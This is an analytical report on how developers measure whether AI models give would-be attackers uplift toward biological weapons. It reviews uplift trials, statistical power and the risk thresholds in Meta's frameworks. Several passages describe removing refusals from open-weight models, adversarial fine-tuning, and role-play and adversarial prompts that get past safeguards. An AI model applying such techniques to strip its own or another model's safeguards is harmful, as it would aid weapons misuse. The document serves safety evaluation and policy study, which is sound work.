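| Scale AI and SecureBio, February 2026 | Computer-based biology tasks | Novices | 4.16 times as accurate | 95% interval: 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | Laboratory work | 153 people | 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks | 95% interval: 0.24 to 2.62 |
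| Meta, July 2024 | Attack planning | Not given | "No significant uplift" | Not given |

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND study of models from the summer of 2023. RAND concluded that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. But even if RAND had divided its 15 teams as evenly as possible between two groups, it could have reliably detected only a very large effect, with a *d* of about 1.4 or more.

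Whether OpenAI's study found statistically significant uplift depended on which comparisons its researchers tested. They compared several measures across five stages, separately for experts and students, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison when there are many. None of the differences was significant after the correction. But OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy.

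OpenAI described its finding as at most a mild uplift and thought GPT-4 might help experts find information about biological threats. It also acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. With about 25 people in each group, the formula above puts the smallest detectable effect at a *d* of about 0.8. Readers can see OpenAI's scores, so they can disagree with its interpretation. Meta's single combined score had one advantage over OpenAI's analysis, since its main result did not need such a severe correction.

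In the Los Alamos pilot, employees of the US national laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a harmless procedure with bacteria. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if the model made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap this large or larger in the AI group's favour about a quarter of the time.

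In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) draw on the pilot to argue that uplift studies should not rely on formal significance tests at all, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the studies will usually be too small. They would rather record in detail where people get stuck and how the model helps or misleads them. While preparing the pilot, for example, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

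Such observations can explain why a model did or didn't help, which a p-value cannot. They are less useful for deciding whether a model is safe to release, since that depends on the size of the effect and how many people it would apply to. Detailed observation seems best used alongside a large enough trial.

The clearest result comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the study by the AI training-data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Novices with models were more accurate than the internet-only group, and even the bottom of the confidence interval, 2.63 times that group's accuracy, is a large improvement. On three of the four task sets that had expert scores, the novices with models outperformed experts who had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, about twice as long as Meta allowed for a whole plan.

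Amazon's study is the best guide to what a larger version of Meta's could have detected. For biological weapons, the researchers compared 49 plans that people wrote using the model from the start to 90 written without it. By the same formula, this comparison could reliably detect a *d* of about 0.5, before any correction for testing several scores. But Amazon's decision rule still requires a statistically significant result to find material uplift, so a real effect too small for the study to detect would count as no material uplift, as it would in Meta's study.

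### Later models and the 2024 result

The 2026 result does not show that Meta was wrong about Llama 3. Uplift depends on the model, the people using it, the task, and what they could do without it, and all four differed between the studies. Newer models contain more biological knowledge and make fewer mistakes, and answering questions that have a correct answer is different from writing a plan for an attack. Llama 3 may have provided no meaningful help with planning in 2024, even though a later model made novices four times as accurate on other tasks.

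The fairest comparisons are with models from the same period. Meta reported that Llama 3 405B scored 51% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 41% for an early-2024 version of GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's biological study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so it gives a rough idea of what to expect from Llama 3. It found a small improvement that was not statistically significant. Meta's and RAND's results are consistent with this, although all three studies could have missed the same modest effect.

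The 2026 study shows that tests with human participants can detect large uplift on written biology tasks. It also shows why nobody should apply Meta's finding to later models. Hong and colleagues' reassuring result likewise does not confirm that Llama 3 was safe, because their trial tested different models on different work.

### The best case for Meta's conclusion

Meta took several sensible steps to make its result meaningful. It ran a power analysis before the main study, had specialists score the practical side of an attack as well as the science, and gave participants a realistic set of tools, whereas OpenAI had tested GPT-4 without any. Meta claimed only that the risk was low, not that it was zero, which no study of a practical size could have shown.

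How reassuring Meta's result should be depends on the study's power. Suppose the study had an 80% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. If Llama 3 provided that much uplift, the study would have had a 20% chance of finding nothing significant. If it provided none, the chance would have been 95%. Meta's result would then be almost five times as likely if the model gave no uplift as if it gave that much. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should become about 83% confident that there was no uplift.

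With 95% power, a non-significant result would be 19 times as likely without the uplift as with it, and the same person should become 95% confident that the uplift is absent. With 35% power, as in the example with 20 teams per group, the result would be only about 1.5 times as likely, and their confidence should rise from 50% to 59%. Halsey cites a rule of thumb that a ratio of 8 is moderately strong evidence for no effect and 32 is strong evidence. By that standard, even a study with the usual 80% power would fall short of moderately strong evidence if it reported only a non-significant result. Meta could make a stronger case by publishing the confidence interval, if the interval excludes any uplift large enough to matter.

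## Which version of the model was tested, and what outsiders found

Even if Meta published a narrow confidence interval, it would apply only to the version of Llama 3 that the participants used. People who download the weights can change the model, so an attacker may have a more useful version than the one Meta tested.

### Three versions of one model

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they publish it. A refusal-free version, which some companies call "helpful-only", has the same knowledge but answers nearly everything. A specialised version has had further training on relevant material, such as biology, and may be more capable than the published model.

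The choice of version can determine the result of an uplift study. Suppose Dana and Luis ask Llama 3 about the hardest stage of their plan and it refuses. They go back to the search engine, so for that stage they are in the same position as a control team. Refusals are most likely on the questions where the model could help an attacker most, so a study of the published version will tend to underestimate uplift.

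In the earlier example, a study with 63 teams per group had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point improvement. If Llama 3 could improve plans by 1 point but its refusals cut that benefit in half, the chance of detecting any difference would fall to about 29%. The researchers would probably report no significant uplift, while someone using a copy without refusals would still get the full 1-point improvement. Testing the published version makes more sense for a closed model, whose users have to deal with its refusals.

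### What Meta's participants used

Participants used Llama 3 with several added tools. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not mention removing the models' refusals or training them further on chemistry or biology, so participants probably used the ordinary safety-trained models.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, read Meta's public statements the same way in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They write that, to their knowledge, Meta ran its weapons evaluations without trying to remove the safeguards. They also write that Meta reported neither the methods nor the results, which is too harsh, since the Llama 3 paper outlines both.

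There is some reason to doubt this reading, because a model that kept refusing would have ruined an exercise about planning attacks, and Meta should have noticed the problem in its pilot. It may then have switched to a less restricted model. But a model that didn't refuse would have made the finding of no uplift considerably more convincing, so Meta would probably have mentioned using one.

Meta's other safety work on Llama 3 also dealt mainly with the published model. Its red team, which tries to provoke harmful answers, focused on prompts because Meta thought these were closer to what would happen in the real world. Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests and answers for 13 kinds of hazard, including indiscriminate weapons. The screening model is useful to a company building a chatbot, but an attacker who runs Llama 3 at home can leave it out.

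### Judging a model by what a capable user can make of it

People can train an open-weight model to stop refusing requests, so critics of Meta's approach argue that a developer should judge an open release by what a capable user could turn the model into. The organisers of a 2023 hackathon made an early form of this objection when they gave participants a copy of Llama 2 retrained in this way.

OpenAI's researchers made the objection more formally in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They cite the Llama 3 paper as a recent example of a developer estimating possible harm by measuring how often a model refused unsafe requests. In their view, the key flaw is that such tests examine only the released version. Their description omits Meta's uplift study, which did not measure refusals, but the criticism also applies to that study if participants used the released version.

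A defender of Meta could answer that anyone able to retrain Llama 3 405B is not the low- or moderate-skill attacker Meta was worried about. In 2024, Meta needed 16 high-end chips across two machines to run the model at its original precision, and retraining takes more. This is a fairly strong reply to worries about specialised versions. OpenAI's researchers note that assembling some of the biology training data probably takes more expertise than a novice has.

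The reply is much weaker against tests of refusal-free versions, because novices don't have to make these versions themselves. OpenAI's researchers point out that many open models already have public "uncensored" copies. Testing without refusals therefore seems like the minimum for any open release. Testing a specialised version is more demanding and may represent an attacker who barely exists. But if even that version offers little help, the result can settle the matter, because the developer does not have to guess who might retrain the model.

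### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

OpenAI tried both kinds of retraining before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI examined whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

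The researchers acted as a technically skilled group with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version of gpt-oss that did not refuse requests, one with further training on biology and on using a web browser, and one for hacking. OpenAI kept all three private.

The clearest result came from a set of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The published model scored zero because it refused to answer. The specialised version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Someone who tested only the published model could have wrongly concluded that it was unable to answer the questions.

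The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI also compared it with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. o3 was OpenAI's leading closed model from earlier in 2025, and OpenAI had rated it below High. The specialised gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. The extra training made little difference to its hacking ability.

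Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Meta's participants already had web search, so if Llama 3 would have responded to retraining in the same way, the main thing missing from Meta's test was a refusal-free model, which is the easier of the two versions to make. The comparison is not exact, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily in reasoning, and an older model may have had more to gain from specialised training.

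OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's knowledge in advance by filtering hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. The halving had no obvious effect. With refusals removed, gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as one would expect from o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the halving.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after the retraining. The group was judging its own company's release, although SecureBio and METR gave the researchers feedback. The researchers admit that they may not have found the model's limit, because they had fairly little specialised data, used basic tools, and did not try putting the filtered documents back.

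Performing no better than o3 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 had done so well against expert virologists. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. Comparing test scores also doesn't account for the fact that o3 was a closed model, so OpenAI could still respond to misuse after release.

OpenAI found that on most biology tests, another downloadable model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. It had not retrained the other models, so it probably underestimated what they could do. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount to what open models could already do. It also warned, as Tse and colleagues later did, that small gains from successive releases can add up.

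However, none of these tests had novices try to do something with the model's help. OpenAI measured what an unrestricted model could answer, whereas Meta measured what people could do with a model that was probably restricted. A better test of an open release would give novices a refusal-free model and compare them with a control group. Hong and colleagues came closer in their laboratory trial, which used models without their safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. But participants could use only closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

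### Thinking Machines Lab's assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the company presents it as a strong base for customers to retrain, not as a frontier model. Testing only the published version makes even less sense when a model is mainly meant to be retrained.

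Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the company tested versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The company's later post, *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), describes a separate retraining study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities, along with internal evaluations and tests by four outside organisations. FAR.AI handled the outside testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for hacking.

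The conclusion was that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Inkling was no more capable than its rivals, but the company also asked whether the model's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful knowledge easier to use. This is an improvement on OpenAI's study, which compared models only by their scores. A model that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment might be more useful to a novice than one that does slightly better on a written test.

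The model card gives much less evidence than OpenAI did. It includes no chemical or biological scores for the versions with refusals suppressed. It reports that the published model scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, but an attacker would remove those refusals. The card acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play, and suggests that developers add a filter such as Llama Guard. That will help responsible developers, but the main concern is people who would not follow the advice.

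### Meta's promise for later releases

Meta has since committed to tests much like OpenAI's. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 version of its rules for catastrophic risk, Meta promises "domain-specific capability training" if it is considering releasing a model's weights or letting customers retrain the model through an online service. The aim is to estimate the most the model could do. Meta's 2024 study, as the company described it, would not have met this standard.

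Meta commits less firmly to removing refusals. It writes that its preparations "may" include making a refusal-free version, and that its risk assessments "typically" use a model without safeguards. OpenAI's results suggest that Meta should promise this at least as firmly, because specialised training would reveal little if the model still refused to answer. Meta probably intends to do both, but the text does not require it to.

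Meta also says that when it tests whether the safeguards on an open release are strong enough, it will consider attackers who can retrain the model. This standard is difficult to meet with safeguards that rely on refusals. The promise matters most for models such as Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta cannot recall.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) specifies that its chemical and biological finding is for the model without mitigations. The Llama 3 paper has no similar statement, so it is unclear whether the participants had to deal with refusals.

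### RAND's dialogues with Llama 3.1

Two RAND researchers reached a much more worrying conclusion about the 405-billion-parameter model that Meta had tested. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B and two closed models from 2024, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that the models gave accurate guidance for a demanding virology procedure, which they consider a fair test case for other viruses. They conclude that such models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

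Brent and McKelvey think many safety assessments create a false sense of security by assuming that attackers without tacit knowledge will fail, however good their written advice is. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, along with past efforts to write down how to produce viruses. From these they list the elements a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that language models can put them into words.

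The Norwegian case supports part of this argument, since it shows that a determined person can sometimes do difficult practical work that experts might expect to require a teacher. But he did the work years before models like these existed, which suggests that such a person may not need a model either. It is also a single success, and people who tried something similar and failed are much harder to study. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to virology, since working with living cells involves different problems.

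RAND describes no control group for the dialogues. They may show that Llama 3.1 can give accurate instructions, but not that someone with the model would do better than someone with a library and a search engine. The researchers also had to know the subject fairly well to judge the instructions, so the dialogues are weak evidence of what a novice would get from the same model.

The dialogues therefore do not contradict Meta's result, which came from comparing written plans, not from checking advice about laboratory work. But the dialogues weaken one possible defence of Meta's release, that Llama 3.1 didn't know enough to be useful.

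They also suggest that refusals may not do much to stop a knowledgeable user. Unless the researchers had special access, they were using models with the ordinary safeguards. If those safeguards were in place, an expert could get useful help from the published Llama 3.1 while the untrained people in Meta's study ran into refusals, and a copy that didn't refuse would help the least skilled users most.

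Peppin and colleagues took a more sceptical view of AI and biological risk a year before RAND's paper. The most relevant later evidence is the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with newer models were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than those with only the internet. That result counts against a broad claim that accurate guidance is enough.

But the trial also had rules that a real attacker would not follow. Participants could not study the techniques at home and could use the models only during scheduled sessions. Brent and McKelvey are worried about someone motivated enough to read every evening and keep asking questions for months. Nobody has tested how far such persistence can make up for a lack of training, and it would be hard to do so ethically with anything dangerous.

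### Outside test scores

Dombrowski and colleagues measured how much dangerous capability refusals hide in Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They multiplied a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous biology by the share of dangerous requests it answered. For example, a model that gets 70% of the questions right but answers only 10% of the requests scores 7%. If someone removes the refusals and the model then answers 90% of the requests, its score rises to 63%. The researchers call the difference between the two scores the safety gap.

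The gap grew with model size in both Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. This makes sense because larger models generally know more, so their refusals hide more. If Meta tested the published versions, its result would therefore be least reliable for the 405-billion-parameter model, the most capable one. But the measure is rough, because multiple-choice tests give some credit for guessing and a model may know less about the requests it refuses than about the questions in the test.

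More recent comparisons with human experts no longer include Llama. *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the US developer Reflection, compares 13 open models on four sets of text-only biology questions. None is a Llama model, but one is Meta's Muse Glimmer.

| Test | Subject | Expert reference score | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General laboratory knowledge | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
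| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | Beam, 61% |

Refusals probably had little effect on these results. On World-Class Biology, where Reflection counted them separately, Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and only one model refused more often. Most of the questions are about legitimate research, so they are unlikely to trigger refusals. The scores are therefore a fair guide to the models' knowledge, but they do not measure how readily the models would help with an attack or how much a novice would benefit.

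Inkling came second on the virology test with 55.5%, more than twice the expert score. Its developer found that Inkling added no material risk beyond other open models. That may well be correct, but those models already contain a great deal of biological knowledge. Every model in the comparison beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, including Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a laptop. The lowest score on that test was 48.3%.

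In 2025, OpenAI's researchers warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High level. Muse Glimmer's score does not show that this has happened, because answering questions about pathogens is easier than guiding a novice through the work. But anyone looking for a downloadable model to help with biology in late 2026 would have little reason to choose Llama 3.

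## How Meta's framework defines chemical and biological risk thresholds

A company deciding whether to release a model needs a rule for how much help to an attacker is too much, because expert-level scores on biology tests do not settle the question. Meta agreed to write such a rule in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which ask companies to state the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. It released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 but did not publish its rules, the *Frontier AI Framework*, until February 2025 (Meta, 2025), so it had no published standard when it judged the result of its Llama 3 study.

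### From a feared outcome to a risk level

Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome and works backwards to things it can test. For example, the outcome might be that untrained people become able to use a known biological weapon. Experts describe a threat scenario, a way a certain kind of actor could cause this outcome. In one scenario, a small group might learn enough science to complete complex laboratory work. The experts then list the enabling capabilities, the skills a model would need to make the scenario possible. Here, those capabilities include doctoral-level command of the relevant specialty and the ability to explain technical material to a non-expert.

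Meta tests for these capabilities first. If the model is weak at them, Meta concludes that the model cannot enable the scenario and continues training. If the model is strong, Meta runs deeper tests, which may include an uplift study, and assigns one of three risk levels: critical, high or moderate.

In the 2025 version, each scenario covers one essential part of the path to an outcome. Meta reasoned that if a model cannot get an attacker through that part, the attacker cannot achieve the outcome. This works when there is a single hard barrier, but it could miss a model that helps a little at every stage. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat an attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If a group has a 50% chance at each of four stages, its overall chance is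 about 6%. A model that raises each chance to 70% raises the overall chance to 24%, although the group could have got through any one stage without it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that most companies set their thresholds by what a model can do. Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes because the same capability can serve good and bad ends. That is a fair point, since a biology tutor needs graduate-level knowledge too, but an outcome is much harder to measure than a capability. Meta admits that it has no definitive numerical measure of uplift, so experts discuss the evidence and senior managers approve the result. Two careful groups of experts could therefore assign the same model different risk levels.

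### The three outcomes

Meta's framework has three chemical and biological outcomes:

- CB 1: people with low or moderate skill become able to use known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact.
- CB 2: highly skilled groups become able to produce high-impact biological weapons equivalent to agents that already exist.
- CB 3: highly skilled groups develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

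The Llama 3 study is relevant only to the CB 1 outcome, because the people Meta recruited for it in 2024 had the same two skill levels as the actors in CB 1. Meta describes two scenarios for this outcome. In the first, a small group gains the scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex work, and the study's planning exercise tested part of that ability. In the second, the group can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures, which a planning exercise cannot test.

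CB 2 and CB 3 need different studies because CB 3 concerns skilled people, who already know much of what a model could tell them. Any help is therefore likely to be narrower, and researchers would have to recruit scarce specialists to measure it. The CB 3 scenario also sets a lower bar than the CB 3 outcome, since it describes a group with extensive resources that can "meaningfully accelerate" its work on a new agent. A model could be essential to that acceleration even if the group could develop the weapon without it.

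Meta's list of definitions does not include "medium-impact" or "high-impact", although these terms partly distinguish CB 1 from CB 2. A casualty figure would help outsiders check Meta's decisions. Anterola and colleagues point to laws in California and New York that define a catastrophic risk as one that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

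### "Net new" and the other criteria

An outcome has to meet four criteria before Meta includes it:

- Plausible: Meta can identify a path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome, as Meta describes it, with existing tools and resources.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm would follow at once, or nobody would have a workable way to prevent it.

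An outcome involving a known weapon can still count as "net new", because its description includes who could cause it, on what scale and at what cost. Governments have made chemical weapons before, but it would be new if small groups without training could do so.

Under the 2025 wording, "existing tools" presumably include AI models already in circulation. If a rival published a model that let untrained groups produce a biological weapon, CB 1 would no longer be net new. Meta had said it might remove outcomes that stopped meeting its criteria, so the rule, read literally, would let it drop CB 1 just when the danger had become real. Meta probably didn't intend this, and it changed the wording in 2026. The comparison is now with what people can do using existing tools but "without access to general-purpose AI".

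### An imagined result under "uniquely enable"

In 2025, Meta's framework classed a model as critical risk if it would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta defined such a model as an "essential controlling factor", meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. A high-risk model would provide significant uplift towards a scenario but not enable it, and a moderate-risk model would not provide significant uplift. Meta said it would stop developing a critical-risk model and would not release a high-risk one.

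In a hypothetical test, groups of novices attempt a harmless task that stands in for a difficult stage of an attack. Of every 100 groups, 20 succeed with the internet alone, 40 with Meta's new model, and 38 with a rival's model that anyone can already download.

The new model doubles the success rate, but it is not critical because the scenario would occur without it. Some groups succeed with no model at all, and nearly as many succeed with the rival's model as with Meta's. Whether the new model is high or moderate risk depends on what the control group can use. With Meta's model, 20 more groups in 100 succeed than with the internet alone, which most people would call significant, but only two more succeed than with the rival's model. The framework allows the comparison with the rival's model because Meta's definition of an uplift study lets the control group use textbooks, the internet and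 existing AI models.

The choice of baseline also affects how likely a study is to detect uplift. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%, researchers need about 80 groups with the model and 80 without it. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 38% to 40%, they need about 9,300 of each. A study of realistic size that used the rival's model as its baseline would almost always report no significant uplift, even though the new model helps slightly more.

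"Uniquely enable" is therefore a very high bar in a market with several similar models, because a company would have to be well ahead of its rivals before any of its models could be essential to an attack. Even if a model reached the critical level, under the 2025 rules Meta would look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe, add any it found as new scenarios, and assess the model again, which could lower it to high. This is reasonable because success at one stage of an attack is not a catastrophe, but it also let Meta add new requirements after seeing a worrying result.

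### The moving baseline

The more serious criticism is that each release raises the baseline for the next. In this invented series, every model is about 20% more useful than the best one before it:

| Best model available | Groups that succeed, out of 100 | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – | – |
| First release | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Second release | 29 | 5 | 9 |
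| Third release | 35 | 6 | 15 |
| Fourth release | 42 | 7 | 22 |

If the companies had agreed that a gain of 10 groups in 100 was too much, all four models would pass with a moving baseline, even though twice as many groups succeed by the end as at the start. The third and fourth models would fail if the baseline were the internet alone.

The standard reply is that a developer is responsible only for the risk it adds. If Meta had withheld its model in the earlier example, attackers could have used the rival's, and 38 groups would have succeeded instead of 40. Researchers and businesses would have lost a useful model for very little added safety. Tse and colleagues accept the basic logic, writing that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. A rule that compared every new model with the internet of 2021 could also block releases long after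 they had stopped making a difference to risk.

This is a strong reply for any single release, but weaker for a company that publishes several models. If Meta had made the second and fourth models in the table, it would have added 12 successful groups in total, but no more than 7 with either model. It would also have compared the fourth model with a baseline that the second had helped to raise. A company could avoid this by leaving its own earlier models out of the comparison.

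The reply also assumes that attackers can use the alternative. Suppose the rival's model is closed and its filters block 80 of the 100 groups, who go back to the internet. About 16 of those 80 succeed, along with about 8 of the 20 who get past the filters, for a total of 24. If Meta then publishes weights that anyone can use without filters, 40 succeed. Meta's model has added 16 successful groups, not 2, although it is barely more capable than the rival's. Meta's definition of an uplift study refers only to "existing AI models" and does not distinguish open models from well-guarded closed ones.

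Anterola and colleagues include this difference in a formula for expected harm. They multiply the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm a success would cause. They then adjust the result for how the developer releases the model. A public online service counts as 1, and open weights can count as more. An uplift study mainly measures the chance of success, so it would not show whether a free, private model leads more people to try.

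Withholding a model does little if rivals release similar ones, so each company has a reason to release its own. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts a weaker trigger for its safeguards, the others face pressure to match it. They want companies to share a minimum standard, which would remove some of that pressure.

A moving baseline can affect how carefully a company tests a model as well as how it judges the result. Tse and colleagues recommend intensive evaluation and an outside audit for open models that exceed the best closed ones, but only simplified evaluation for those well below them. That saves effort when the best closed models are harmless. If the closed models have become dangerous, a model well below them could be dangerous too, yet it would get only the simplified evaluation. Tse and colleagues recognise part of this problem, since they also say that a comparison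 at release does not settle how much harm could follow.

### Reflection's trial of Beam

Reflection ran an uplift trial that compared Beam only with another AI model. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes 20 participants with no more than an undergraduate education, none of it in science or technology. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Reflection hid the models' names from them. Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus in a laboratory, with only their assigned model to help them. Nobody did any laboratory work.

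An expert scored the plans on 14 indicators, with more weight on those that mattered most to success. The indicators made up 80% of the final score, and the other 20% depended on how far each plan got through the necessary sequence of stages.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
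| Highest score | About 4 | 56 |

One person accounted for about 85% of the points in the Kimi K3 group. Without that person, the group's average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no group without AI. Kimi K3 may have greatly helped the one novice in ten who scored 56, or that novice could have been unusually able and scored the same with only the internet. The median score of zero does not reflect this result, even though unusually able novices are among the people of most concern in a security test.

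The trial was also too small to support strong conclusions about Beam. If one novice in ten could produce a high-scoring plan with it, a group of ten would still include no such person about a third of the time. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that a few participants could change the averages substantially. It used the trial as evidence alongside tests of the model's knowledge, refusals and ability to complete tasks with software tools.

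The trial gave no sign that Beam helps novices more than Kimi K3 does, a narrower conclusion that is easier to defend. This is almost enough to support Reflection's rating of "Limited" risk, because Reflection rates models relative to comparable open ones. But if releasing Kimi K3 was a mistake, Reflection's method would make that mistake the standard for the next model. A developer that comes after Reflection can now use either model as its baseline.

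Reflection has a better rule for hacking. It considers a model critical if it makes a decisive contribution that neither a released open model nor a leading model "without robust mitigations" could have made. This excludes well-guarded closed models from the baseline, so a developer cannot justify publishing a capability by pointing to a rival that restricts it with effective filters. Meta could adopt the same distinction for chemical and biological weapons.

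### The April 2026 definitions

On April 7, 2026, Meta replaced its rules with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which changed both the tests and the outcomes. The next day, it published the post *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
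| High | Provides significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | Provides no significant uplift | Could not substantially contribute to any scenario |
| Baseline for "net new" | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources without general-purpose AI |
| What a control group may use | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI models | The same |
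| CB 1 | Known medium-impact weapons, low- and moderate-skill actors | The same outcome with different scenarios |
| CB 2 | High-impact biological weapons | High-impact biological or chemical weapons |
| CB 3 | New high-impact biological weapons | The same |

A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is a "material factor" in it, which is a lower standard than being essential. If two neighbours each offer a burglar a ladder, neither ladder is essential, because he could use the other, but the one he uses is a material factor in the burglary. On this reading, the imagined model that doubles novices' success would be high risk even though a rival's model works nearly as well.

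Meta could still reach a milder conclusion. It says its chemical and biological tests should detect a "material increase in risk", and a rise from 38 to 40 successful groups may not count as one. The new test is clearly stricter only if Meta also excludes other AI models from the comparison. The new "net new" criterion suggests that it does, but the unchanged definition of an uplift study suggests that it doesn't. Meta was clearer about hacking, where several of its scenarios compare an attack's cost or speed with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". It could settle the question by adding the same phrase to CB 1, CB 2 and CB 3.

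Meta's change log lists "substantially contribute" as the replacement for "uniquely enable" at both the high and critical levels. That overstates the change at the high level, where the 2025 test was already significant uplift. The critical level changed more, because a model can now reach it based on what it could contribute before Meta gives anyone outside the company access, for example if someone steals the weights. A model can also still reach that level by meeting the "uniquely enable" test.

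Meta also rewrote the scenarios for CB 1. It removed the one about consistently carrying out laboratory procedures and added one in which people with low or moderate skill learn to make an otherwise low-impact attack more harmful. This probably makes the threshold easier to reach. It also makes laboratory results that show little uplift, such as those of Hong and colleagues, less reassuring under Meta's rules, because a model could contribute to the new scenario without making anyone better at laboratory work.

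Adding chemical weapons to CB 2 closed a gap in the 2025 outcomes, which covered chemical weapons only for people with low or moderate skill. A model that helped trained chemists produce a high-impact chemical weapon would not have fitted any of the three outcomes.

Meta also widened the range of models the framework covers. In 2025, it defined frontier AI as models that surpass the most advanced existing ones, though elsewhere in the document it included models that match them. Under the narrower definition, a dangerous model that only matched the most advanced ones could have fallen outside the framework. The 2026 version includes any model likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could, without safeguards, contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario. It also includes any model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, regardless of how it compares with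 other models.

### The refusal criteria

The thresholds describe a model before safeguards. For a model above the moderate level, Meta also needs evidence that safeguards reduce the risk. Its example of such evidence uses BioTIER, a SecureBio test of whether models refuse hazardous biology requests. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time in normal use, and at least 40% of the time against a typical set of adversarial attacks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Meta may raise these figures for more capable models or riskier kinds of release.

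An 80% refusal rate is high for an open model. Reflection ran BioTIER on 13 open models for *Beam Model Technical Report*, and none refused 80% of the 398 high-risk requests. Meta's Muse Glimmer came closest with 77.1%, followed by Beam with 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with 61.3%. The other ten refused 35.9% or less.

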